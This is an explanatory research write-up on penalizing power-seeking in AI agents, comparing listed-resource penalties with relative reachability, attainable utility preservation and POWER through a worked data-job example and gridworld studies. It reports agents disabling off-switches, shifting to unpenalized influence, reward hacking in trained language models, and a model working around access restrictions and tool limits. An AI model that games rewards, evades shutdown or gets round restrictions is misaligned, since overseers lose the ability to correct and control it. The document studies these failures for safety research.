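# Can general measures of power catch what lists of penalized resources miss?

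## What a list of penalized resources leaves out

Some AI systems now work as agents, carrying out tasks such as repairing software over many steps with little supervision. An agent can end up with more influence than its task required. It may keep a password, hold on to spare computing power, or arrange things so that people depend on it. AI safety researchers have proposed discouraging this during training with a penalty, a deduction from the score that shapes the agent's behavior.

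The simplest approach is to list resources and privileges and assign a penalty to each. General power measures instead try to express in one number how much an agent could bring about, without naming particular resources. Relative reachability is based on which situations remain within reach, attainable utility preservation on how well the agent could pursue other goals, and empowerment on how much control its actions carry, in bits. Whether any of them improves on a list depends on what a list misses, which takes some reinforcement learning vocabulary to explain.

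### Rewards, values and penalties

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. An *agent* is in some *state*, its current situation, and takes an *action*, which leads to a new state. It also receives *rewards*, numbers that the designers have tied to the results they want. The agent chooses actions using a rule called its *policy*, usually written π, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. For a language-model agent working on a company's servers, the state consists of the files, the running programs, the user accounts and the text of the conversation so far. An action may be a typed command or an email, and the policy is the model itself.

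Designers commonly give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward that comes *t* steps from now by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for about 0.35. The *value function* V^π(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state *s* and follows policy π:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

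Here E stands for the average over chance events. Value matters because influence tends to bring reward later. For example, an agent gets no reward for keeping a password on the day it does so. But if the password makes next month's work easier, the state in which the agent holds it has a higher value, so training can favor keeping it even though nobody ever rewarded keeping passwords.

A penalty changes the reward. If R(s, a) is the task reward for action *a* in state *s*, and P(s, a) measures whatever the designers wish to discourage, then the agent trains on

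R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λP(s, a)

where the *penalty weight* λ sets how much the penalty counts against the task. In an *enumerated penalty*, P is a sum over a fixed list. Each item *i* carries a charge cᵢ, and a detector hᵢ returns 1 if the agent has acquired that item and 0 if it has not, so that P = Σ cᵢhᵢ(s, a). Anything off the list contributes exactly zero, whatever the value of λ. General measures keep the first formula and put something else in the place of the sum.

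### Four ways to repair a data job

Suppose a company's nightly data job has failed and an agent with administrator access can repair it in four ways. The designers' list has one entry, a deduction of 1 for keeping a credential, and λ is 1.

| Option | What the agent does | Task reward | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Repairs the job and stops | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Repairs the job and keeps an administrator credential | 1 | 1 | 0 |
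| C | Repairs the job so that staff must ask the agent for every later change | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| D | Repairs the job and writes a guide that lets staff run it alone | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

Option C has a higher total than A because the job runs faster, so an agent that maximizes the total picks C. An administrator could revoke the credential in B in a minute, but C gives the agent a standing say over every change to a process the company relies on, and the list does not penalize that. Raising λ to 10 would lower B's total to −9 and leave C's at 1.5.

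With these numbers, the list does not change the agent's choice, because C already has the highest task reward. But if the credential let the agent work even faster, so that B earned 1.6 before the deduction, the agent would choose B without the penalty and C with it. This shift from penalized forms of influence to forms the penalty does not cover is called *displacement*. An auditor who counted kept credentials before and after the penalty was added would wrongly conclude that it had fully worked.

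Lengthening the list could rule out C but still miss other ways of making staff depend on the agent. A further deduction of 1 for making staff ask permission would lower C's score to 0.5, and D would win, as the company would presumably want. But the agent could also write a repair so tangled that staff, though free to change it, in practice always came back to the agent for help. If that repair ran as fast as C, it would earn 1.5, because neither entry would penalize it.

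### Why lists run out

This problem predates language-model agents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and will probably knock over a vase in its path. Its designers can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and "it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every possible disruption". *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives the example of a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, because nobody thought to penalize that.

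Amodei and colleagues argue that a reward covering one aspect of a large environment may implicitly give no weight to the rest, so the agent may cause major disruption elsewhere for even a tiny gain on its task. They suggest penalizing influence as well as damage. For example, the designers of a cleaning robot might not want it to bring its water bucket into a room of delicate electronic equipment, even if it has no plan to mop there, because it would then be in a position to damage the equipment.

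Positions of influence are probably harder to list than things an agent might break, such as a vase. Whether a password, a file format or a habit among the staff confers influence depends on its context, so a list will penalize some things too much and others too little. For example, it will apply the full penalty for a credential to a server that nobody uses and none for a repair that only the agent understands.

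An agent in training also searches for high-scoring behavior, which makes gaps in the list more likely to matter. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* argues that if plan X scores best and the designers add a penalty to exclude it, the next-best plan may be the one most similar to X that avoids the penalty. This assumes that close substitutes for X exist and that the search is good enough to find them. A weak agent with few options might fall back on something harmless, but the second assumption becomes more plausible as agents improve.

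In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a reward that covers only some of the attributes of the world that people care about. They state necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing such a reward indefinitely drives overall utility arbitrarily low. Outcomes can improve if the reward refers to the full state of the world or if people can revise it over time. A general power measure resembles the first change and a regularly updated list the second, although the theorem concerns everything people value, and the agent's power is at most one part of that. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and finds conditions under which a reward can be catastrophic even though the agent cares about every attribute that people care about. Even a complete list would therefore not guarantee a good outcome.

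Lists are still the natural tool when agents work in text, because a second language model can read what an agent did and flag named behaviors. *SysAdmin* (2026), a test of power-seeking in frontier models, scores agents for behaviors that include self-preservation, increasing autonomy, resource acquisition, environment modification and strategic concealment. The judging model flagged power-seeking in 1.82% of cases overall. A designer could turn this scheme into an enumerated penalty by subtracting a fixed amount of reward for each flag.

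Headings this broad cover more than a deduction for credentials does, but they leave a lot to the judge. The judge might count Option C as increasing autonomy, or might treat it as only a fast repair. All four repairs modify the environment. Human reviewers of the *SysAdmin* judgments agreed with every "benign" verdict they checked, but overturned 11 of the 51 "power-seeking" verdicts. If the verdicts had been used as penalties, those 11 would have penalized acceptable conduct. The agreement on benign cases is reassuring about how the judge applied the headings, but much less so about forms of influence that no heading covers.

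### The evidence for displacement

A brief search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment in which researchers trained a language-model agent under a power penalty and measured a shift toward unpenalized influence. There is a good argument for expecting this shift, but for now it is a prediction. The closest experiments are about the quality of written answers.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a counselor's replies to patients. The reward came from a second model that predicts which reply a psychologist would prefer. Training on that reward alone taught the counselor to exploit the predictor's quirks. The share of replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%, and scores on an outside benchmark of counseling quality fell from a peak of 3.69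 to 3.39 while the reward kept rising. The researchers then added a list of penalized habits that grew during training. Every five steps, a language model read a sample of replies, looked for bad habits that the reward seemed to favor, and could add one to the list. A judge checked each reply against the list, and the training program subtracted 0.5 for each habit found.

The growing list worked fairly well. The benchmark score late in training was 3.84, and the habits the list named became less common. A follow-up experiment bears more on displacement. Baldo and colleagues took the habits they had discovered, built about 15,000 training examples in which a clean reply beat a reply with a listed habit, and retrained the reward model on them. They then trained a counselor on the corrected reward. Its benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward climbed, and the new habits were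 mostly different from the old ones, so closing the known loopholes had led to others. This experiment corrected the reward model and dealt with habits of phrasing, so its result supports the general mechanism but is not direct evidence about power.

Any list that grows by observation can add an item only after the item has appeared. With this method, a habit must appear in several replies first. That delay does little harm when the habit is an opening word, but for an agent working in a real company, the first few appearances of an unlisted kind of influence may be the ones that matter.

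A fixed list of things to reward can go wrong in a similar way. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, rewarding answers that met a checklist of criteria for each question. In one medical run with an accurate grader, judges who used the checklist preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions, but judges of the same kind without the checklist preferred the untrained model's on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

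Mahmoud and colleagues point to the make-up of the checklists as an explanation. About 90% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and under 9% rewarded it for avoiding errors or other faults. It is far easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead. This is a problem for lists of penalized resources, which consist entirely of things to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence on the cause is correlational, and they trained only one model per configuration.

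*Countdown-Code* (2026) provides a counterexample. In this test bed, a model can earn reward by cheating, and a flat penalty for detected cheating was enough for true performance to recover and keep improving. The penalty worked because every way of cheating involved tampering with a file, and a simple comparison of the files before and after caught all of them. A list of one item can be complete when all the bad behavior passes through one point that a program can check. Influence over a company does not seem to have such a point. Option C changes only the job that the agent was asked to repair.

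Agents outside training experiments have also found ways past obstacles. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by the AI company Anthropic in October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action by the company's model Claude. It reports that Claude worked around restrictions to reach data behind an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own page-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. The behavior resembles displacement in that the model took another route when a barrier closed the first. But the barriers were technical, there was no sign that a training penalty on power caused the behavior, and the model gained information for the task at hand.

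### Four tests for a general measure

A general measure must first catch influence that nobody listed. In the data job example, with λ at 1, the agent prefers D only if the penalty on C exceeds the penalty on D by more than 0.3. The measure has to produce that difference without its definition mentioning staff who must ask permission.

Designers must also be able to compute a general measure of power. Training requires calculating a penalty for a very large number of actions, and an agent that works in text and software has more possible states than anyone could list. If a definition requires surveying everything that could happen on a company's servers, designers can't use it until someone finds an adequate way to estimate the result.

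The third test is whether the measure avoids deterring useful work. Option D changes the company's situation considerably, because staff can then do something they could not do before. If the measure penalizes D by over 0.2 more than A, an agent choosing between the two will make the bare repair and write no guide. If it also penalizes A by more than 1, and doing nothing scores zero, the agent scores higher by leaving the job broken.

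Finally, the measure must be hard to game. Training under a penalty favors any behavior that lowers the measured number, including behavior that leaves the agent's real influence unchanged. The argument about the nearest unblocked plan applies here too. A general measure has no missing entries, but wherever it differs from the agent's actual power, there may be a plan that keeps the power and avoids the penalty.

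---

This note is for the editor and is not part of the section. I left out the MACHIAVELLI power labels because the only page that has them (Pan's 2026 thesis) reprints a paper that the research tool blocked as "not to be used". The researcher has asked whether the reprint may be cited but has no answer yet. I used the *SysAdmin* headings instead as the example of a list applied to text, and I can add the labels if you confirm that the reprint may be cited.

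## Counting reachable states and attainable goals

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP) both compare what the agent could bring about after an action with what it could have brought about if it had acted differently, usually if it had done nothing. Researchers developed both measures mainly to keep agents from breaking things, which affects how well the measures deal with influence.

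### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, built their measure from a simpler quantity, the reachability of one state from another. If the agent is in state x and needs N steps to get to state y, then

Reach(x; y) = max_π E[γ^N]

Here max_π means the agent follows the best policy for reaching y, and γ is a discount factor, as it was for rewards. With γ = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73. Reachability is 1 for the agent's current state and 0 for a state it can never reach. If γ = 1, distance has no effect, and reachability is the probability that the agent ever arrives.

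The obvious way to turn this into a penalty is to measure how hard it has become to get back to a *baseline*, such as the state the agent would be in if it had done nothing. But an agent that breaks a vase can never return to a state in which the vase is whole. It incurs the maximum penalty at once and can then break ninety-nine more vases for free. Relative reachability avoids this problem by averaging over all states:

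P_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ_y max(Reach(s′; y) − Reach(s; y), 0)

In this formula, s is the agent's current state, s′ is the baseline, and |S| is the number of possible states. For each state y, the formula takes y's reachability from the baseline and subtracts its reachability from the current state. The max turns negative results into zero, so only losses of reachability count.

Suppose a room holds three vases, and the only thing that can change is which of them are broken. There are eight possible states, and an agent that has touched nothing can reach all of them. With γ = 1, breaking one vase makes four of the eight states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking two gives a penalty of 0.75, and breaking all three gives 0.875. Each further vase adds less to the penalty than the one before.

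Krakovna and colleagues compared relative reachability with a penalty for failing to return to the baseline, using a small grid where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right and can later push it back. Even then, the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so neither route lets it restore the exact starting state. The penalty for failing to return to the baseline was therefore the same for both routes, and the agent took the shorter one. With relative reachability, it took the longer route, because a box in the corner makes many more states unreachable.

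Applied to the data job, the formula would probably give little or no penalty to Option C, in which staff must ask the agent for every later change. An agent that can refuse changes can also drop the requirement, so it can still reach almost every state it could reach before. Option D might even get a larger penalty than C, since staff who have learned to run the job alone can't unlearn it. Krakovna and colleagues note that one could replace the max with an absolute value so that gains count too, as the AUP penalty does.

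### From states to goals

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures the agent's ability to achieve goals, whereas Krakovna and colleagues had measured its access to states. The designers supply a set of *auxiliary goals*, each with its own reward function. They use these goals only to measure what the agent could achieve, and the agent never has to pursue them.

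For each auxiliary goal *i*, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward that the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued that goal as well as possible. This is the goal's *attainable utility*. It differs from the value function V^π in that it assumes the best possible policy for the goal, whatever policy the agent really follows. With ∅ standing for the *no-op*, the action of doing nothing for one step, the AUP penalty is

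Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The vertical bars mean that a rise and a fall of the same size count equally. Turner and colleagues then divide by a scaling term,

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

and subtract the result from the task reward R(s, a):

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The scaling term is there because the units of reward are arbitrary. If the designers multiply every auxiliary reward by ten, the best way to pursue each goal stays the same, but every attainable utility becomes ten times as large. Dividing by Scale cancels this factor. The fraction then expresses the change as a share of what the agent could have achieved on the auxiliary goals after a no-op. As long as auxiliary rewards are never negative, an action that only reduces the agent's abilities can't push this fraction above 1, because the agent can't lose more than it had, but an action that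 increases them can.

Relative reachability is nearly a special case of AUP. Suppose the designers choose one auxiliary goal for each possible state, and each goal gives a reward of 1 for reaching its state and 0 otherwise. If the agent can collect this reward only once, its attainable utility for the goal is γ^N averaged over chance events, which is the reachability of that state. If it could stay in the state and collect the reward at every step, its attainable utility would be much higher. Even with the once-only reward, the two measures differ because relative reachability doesn't count gains, and it divides by the number of states where AUP divides by Scale.

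Using goals also saves a lot of computation. Relative reachability needs a number for every pair of states, so a world with 1,000 states requires a million numbers. AUP needs one Q-function for each auxiliary goal, however many states there are, although learning each one gets harder as the world grows.

### The data job under AUP

Suppose the designers of the data-job agent choose three auxiliary goals: to keep being consulted by staff, to read the company's customer table, and to change the job's nightly report. In the table of examples, each repair is a single action and the attainable utilities are invented.

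| Option | Keep being consulted | Read the customer table | Change the nightly report | Penalty | Task reward | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: repairs and stops | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B: keeps a credential | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1 | −0.10 |
| C: staff must ask the agent | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
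| D: writes a guide for staff | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.80 |

For C, the penalty is |0.90 − 0.50| + |0.20 − 0.20| + |0.80 − 0.30| = 0.90. The no-op values add up to 1, so dividing by Scale does not change the penalties, and the agent picks A.

C had the highest total under the one-item list, but under AUP it has a lower total than both A and D. The penalty on C exceeds the penalty on D by 0.50, more than the 0.3 needed to make the agent prefer D to C. But the penalty on D also exceeds the penalty on A by 0.30, and any difference over 0.2 is enough to stop the agent from writing the guide. So the company gets a working data job and no guide, even though the guide makes the agent less necessary. Most of D's penalty arises because staff consult the agent less after D, and the absolute value makes the penalty for this loss of influence the same as for an equal gain.

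The penalty makes the agent avoid C even when no auxiliary goal mentions consultation or permission. If the designers drop the first goal, "keep being consulted", which arguably comes very close to naming the influence that C creates, two goals remain. C still raises the agent's attainable utility for changing the nightly report from 0.30 to 0.80, because nobody else can change the job without the agent's agreement. Scale becomes 0.5 and the penalty on C becomes 0.5/0.5 = 1, so C's total falls to 0.50. D now has the highest total, 1.00, because its largest change no longer counts.

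### Why influence should show up across many goals

AUP depends on this kind of spillover because it can catch an unlisted form of influence only if that influence changes how well the agent can pursue goals the designers chose without considering it. Turner told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that when he wrote the 2019 paper he had only an informal idea of why this should happen. He reasoned that an agent that dies can pursue neither of two unrelated goals, and an agent that becomes faster can probably pursue both better. He began his work on power partly to find a formal explanation.

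The result was a definition of power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, call it POWER, in capitals:

POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random from a distribution D, rather than the task reward, and E averages over such draws. V*_R(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted reward an agent starting in state s can achieve under R, so its average is the agent's average attainable utility. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can't control it. The discount weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step and keeps it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

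Suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. In a dead end, the agent gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can settle in either of two states, it will choose the better one, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, all one step away, its POWER is 0.9. If the agent can stay where it is or visit a second state, but must return after every visit, its POWER is between 1/2 and 2/3, at about 0.59 when γ = 0.9.

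Turner and colleagues prove that if the options in one state include a copy of all the useful options in another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most distributions of goals. The proof works by swapping rewards. For example, suppose going left leads to one final outcome and going right leads to a choice of two. Of the six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three outcomes, two put the best outcome on the left and four put it on the right. For any assignment that favors left, exchanging the left outcome's reward with that of a particular outcome on the right gives an assignment that favors right, so left can never be better in a majority of cases.

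This is a good reason to expect a general measure to catch influence that nobody listed. After Option C the agent can still do roughly what it could do after a plain repair, and it can also block or delay other people's changes. The argument is the same whether the extra options come from a password, a server or a rule that staff must ask permission.

The theorem, however, covers only ideal agents in worlds with a finite number of fully visible states. It also guarantees only that POWER will not be lower for most distributions, and the gain may be too small to affect training. In the data job, C does not help with the goal of reading the customer table. POWER also depends on D. If D puts all the reward on being shut down, the shutdown state has the highest POWER.

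AUP and POWER are closely related but measure different things. AUP adds up absolute changes, so its penalty before scaling is at least as large as the change in total attainable utility. Option D lowers one attainable utility by 0.30 and raises another by 0.10, so the agent's total falls by 0.20 but the penalty is 0.40. AUP therefore also penalizes actions that change what the agent can do without making it more powerful.

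### The 2019 gridworld study

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent can move one square at a time or do nothing. In four of them, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. In the fifth, Offset, it earns 1 for getting a vase off a conveyor belt. A level lasts at most 20 steps. Each level has one side effect that subtracts 2 points from a hidden score, which the researchers used for evaluation and never gave to the agent.

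| Level | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Model-free AUP | AUP with planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Offset | Putting the rescued vase back on the belt | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
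| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The researchers deliberately used meaningless auxiliary goals. By default, they drew 30 reward functions for each trial, each assigning a random number between 0 and 1 to every state of the level. They set λ to 0.67 and γ to 0.996. The model-free agent learned its attainable utilities by trial and error over 6,000 episodes, moving at random for the first 4,000, and the researchers averaged its performance over 50 trials. The planning agent used the same learned utilities but could also look nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level.

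Without a penalty, the agent went straight for the goal, wedging the crate into the corner, bumping into the person and disabling the off-switch. With AUP and planning, it avoided the side effect in every level, even though nobody had told it that crates, people or switches mattered.

The researchers also varied the number of auxiliary goals for the model-free agent and found that five were enough. This is evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. If they were largely unrelated, the agent would probably need an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't push the crate into the corner".

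When λ was above 1, the agent never ended a level by reaching the goal. Reaching the goal ends the level, after which the agent can achieve nothing on any auxiliary goal. Every Qᵢ(s, a) is then zero, so Penalty equals Scale and the fraction is exactly 1. The agent's total for finishing is 1 − λ, which is negative for any λ above 1, while doing nothing incurs no penalty. This threshold exists because reaching the goal ends the level. In the data job, the agent is still running after the repair, and Option A has a penalty of only 0.10.

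The Correction level is the one most relevant to power. The level ends after two steps, too soon for the agent to reach the goal, unless the agent disables an off-switch. To pass, the agent must leave the switch alone and be shut down with the task undone. The model-free agent failed at the default setting and left the switch alone only when λ exceeded 1. It compared disabling the switch now with waiting one step, and because it could still disable the switch after that step, it found almost no difference between the two. The planning agent looked far enough ahead to account for the shutdown that would follow from waiting.

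Relative reachability failed two levels. Turner and colleagues attribute the failures to its baseline and to its counting only losses, and they expected it to pass all five levels if it followed AUP on both, even though it would still count states. In the three main gridworlds tested by Krakovna and colleagues, relative reachability and attainable utility both did well when they used the same stepwise baseline. So the evidence from small grids doesn't favor measuring attainable goals over counting reachable states.

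The study does show that random goals can carry useful information about side effects. Small levels are also useful for finding faults, because each one isolates a single incentive and makes a failure easy to explain. A penalty that leads an agent to disable an off-switch in a 20-step game needs fixing before anyone tries it in a company.

The study is much weaker evidence about influence. Four of the five levels test whether the agent damages or disturbs something, and the people in them are obstacles or bystanders. Only Correction involves control, but the agent can only escape shutdown in that level, not gain power over anyone else. No level lets the agent become useful to people and then hard to replace, as in Option C.

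Scale is another limit. Turner describes these gridworlds as having dozens of states, predictable dynamics and one immediate side effect per level. He later got good results with a single auxiliary goal in a game with billions of states, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on tiny worlds. But that game was also played on a grid, and the side effects were still physical changes to the board.

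### Choosing the auxiliary goals

Meaningful random goals are harder to generate for an agent that works in text and software. In a gridworld, assigning a random number to each state gives a goal such as "be in the top left square with the crate beside you". On a company's servers, most goals generated this way would depend on details nobody cares about, such as the exact contents of a log file. On AXRP, Turner suggested writing auxiliary goals in the same terms as the real objective, which usually concerns recognizable objects and not every detail of the world. Turner and colleagues had earlier speculated that a few goals somewhat related to the task would work when the agent can't see the whole state. For example, an agent that had learned to handle vases and to clean could later make widgets while being penalized for changing its ability to do either.

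Designers who choose the goals by hand can choose badly. If the designers of the data-job agent worry mainly about privacy and keep only the goal of reading the customer table, the scores at λ = 1 change a lot.

| Auxiliary goals | A | B | C | D | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.80 | A |
| Customer table and nightly report | 0.80 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | D |
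| Customer table only | 1.00 | −2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | C |
| All three, customer-table rewards ten times as large | 0.96 | −1.32 | 1.18 | 1.06 | C |

When the auxiliary set includes only the customer table, C receives no penalty. A, C and D have the same totals as they did under the list with one entry for credentials, and the agent again picks C. A badly chosen auxiliary set therefore works like a list and misses what the list missed.

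Even so, an auxiliary goal covers more than an entry on a list. The goal of reading the customer table makes the agent avoid any action that gives it easier access to the table, whether through a credential, a copied file or a helpful colleague. One goal can also make up for gaps in another. The three goals can form seven sets, and C scores best only when the customer table is the sole goal. The numbers are invented, so this example isn't evidence, but it illustrates why a varied set should be safer than a single goal.

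The last row of the table shows a less obvious problem. All three goals are present, but the designers have scored success at reading the customer table with numbers ten times as large. Scale cancels a change of units only if the change applies to every goal. Here the customer table accounts for most of Scale, so the large changes that C makes to the other two goals count for little. The gridworld study avoided this problem by drawing all its rewards from the same range. Designers who write their own goals would have to put them on a common range themselves.

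Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, argue that AUP moves the difficulty of specification without removing it. They describe an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the total mass of its waste. The system may choose a reaction that produces a small amount of toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. AUP lets the designers add value functions that distinguish toxic from harmless waste, but they need to know in advance which differences matter, and they can get this wrong just as they can get the task reward wrong.

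This criticism is strongest where designers want the penalty to separate good changes from bad ones. Detecting influence with auxiliary goals is easier, because the influence only has to help or hinder those goals. The 2019 results suggest that quite arbitrary goals are enough for this in a small world. Whether a manageable number would be enough for an agent dealing with people and software has to be tested outside gridworlds.

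Proofs don't yet settle the choice either. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a version of AUP for agents that can't see the full state and must act on beliefs about it. The penalty averages the changes in expected utility over a set of auxiliary goals scaled from 0 to 1, which may include keeping the off-switch within reach. The proofs don't assume a specific set, and for reversibility it is enough that the auxiliary goals are diverse relative to the agent's other goals. But a reversible action can still give the agent influence. The company could reverse Option C by dropping the permission rule, but the agent would keep its influence until then.

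## Choosing the baseline and whether gains or losses count

In the data job, the AUP penalty compared each repair with a single no-op and treated rises and falls in attainable utility alike. Designers could use a different baseline, and they could penalize only losses of ability or only gains. In gridworld experiments, these choices have mattered more than whether the measure counts states or goals.

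### Three baselines

The *starting-state baseline* is the state of the world when the agent began work. It is easy to define, but it penalizes the agent for changes that would have happened without it. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a conveyor-belt restaurant. A dish of sushi moves one square along the belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry customer eats it at the end. The agent can then no longer reach any state in which the dish exists, so its penalty goes up. It can avoid this increase by taking the sushi off the belt, which is called *interference*. On a company's servers, the same baseline could give an agent a reason to stop staff from withdrawing its old permissions.

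The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by interfering. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposed an early version that compares the actual world with one where nobody managed to turn the AI on. Later researchers mostly compared it with a world where the agent is running but takes the no-op at every step. The two baselines could differ in an office. If the company had never installed the agent, an engineer would probably have repaired the data job by morning. If the agent is installed and does nothing, staff may assume it is dealing with the failure and wait.

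The inaction baseline can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work. In another of the test worlds, a vase on a conveyor belt will fall off the end and break, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off the belt. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent therefore does best by taking the vase off, collecting the reward and putting the vase back on the belt.

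The data job has the same problem. Option A, the plain repair, raises the agent's attainable utility for changing the nightly report by 0.10 compared with inaction, and the difference lasts as long as the job works. If the agent earns its reward of 1 once but is penalized 0.10 at every step, the penalties cancel the reward after ten steps. The agent could stop the penalties by breaking the job again.

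The *stepwise inaction baseline*, which Turner and colleagues introduced with AUP, is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. Once the vase is off the belt, doing nothing leaves it off, so the agent has no reason to put it back. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline because the baseline penalizes each effect only once and never penalizes inaction.

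Its weakness is *delayed effects*. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and the agent could still take it off. When the vase later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had done nothing on that step, so the baseline includes the broken vase. A penalty that compares only the states right after each action misses the damage.

### The off switch and inaction rollouts

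The same weakness explains why the model-free AUP agent disabled its off switch in the 2019 gridworld study. Turner and colleagues consider a simplified case with one auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent is on. The operators will shut the agent down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch immediately has a value of 1/(1 − γ) = 250 for this goal.

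They value a single no-op at γ/(1 − γ) = 249, almost as much, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling it now is therefore only 1, but would be 250 if the comparison were with actually being shut down. Arguably the penalty should even be 0, since the agent is still on while it waits.

With λ at the study's default of 0.67, dividing by Scale turns that penalty into a deduction of about 0.003. Reaching the goal afterwards still adds 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, so the agent scores much higher by disabling the switch.

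The usual repair is an *inaction rollout*, which uses a model of the environment to continue both branches of the comparison with further no-ops. Turner's 2020 post *Attainable Utility Preservation* describes comparing disabling the switch and then waiting four steps with waiting five steps. By the end, the agent is on in one branch and off in the other, and the difference is about 250. If Scale stays at 249, the penalty for disabling the switch is now about 0.67, more than the 0.33 the agent can gain by finishing. So it leaves the switch alone, as the planning agent did in the gridworld study.

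A comparison at one later step still misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over all later steps:

RV(s) = (1 − γ) × (V(s₀) + γV(s₁) + γ²V(s₂) + …)

Here sₖ is the state after k no-ops starting from s, and V is the reachability of one state or the attainable utility of one goal. The penalty compares RV for the two branches. Suppose the vase on the belt breaks after two steps, and the agent could rescue it until then. With γ = 0.9, putting the vase on the belt incurs 0.9², or 81%, of the penalty for smashing it immediately.

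Rollouts can also exaggerate an effect, because the agent can only do nothing after its first action. Lindner and colleagues point out that this lets an agent jump but not plan its landing. Similarly, an agent that takes a database offline to move it never brings it back in the rollout, so a few minutes of maintenance look like a permanent outage. Lindner and colleagues suggest continuing the rollout with the agent's current policy instead of no-ops.

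### Comparing the choices in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure on small grids. The measures were relative reachability, attainable utility, and the simpler penalty for being unable to return to the baseline. For the first two, they tried counting only losses and counting any change. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They scored the agents with a hidden performance function, scaled so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one.

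This table gives the results for relative reachability and attainable utility:

| Desired behavior | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the sushi on the belt | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Leave the rescued vase off the belt | Passes | Fails in most versions | Passes |
| Keep the box out of the corner | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Leave the off switch alone | Passes | Passes only if gains count | Not tested |

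In the sushi world, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. Adding relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting-state baseline lowered the score to 0, so a badly chosen baseline was worse than no penalty. The simpler return penalty passed this test with every baseline. With the starting-state baseline, however, it passed only because the agent could never restore the starting state, so the penalty was always at its maximum and didn't affect the agent's choice.

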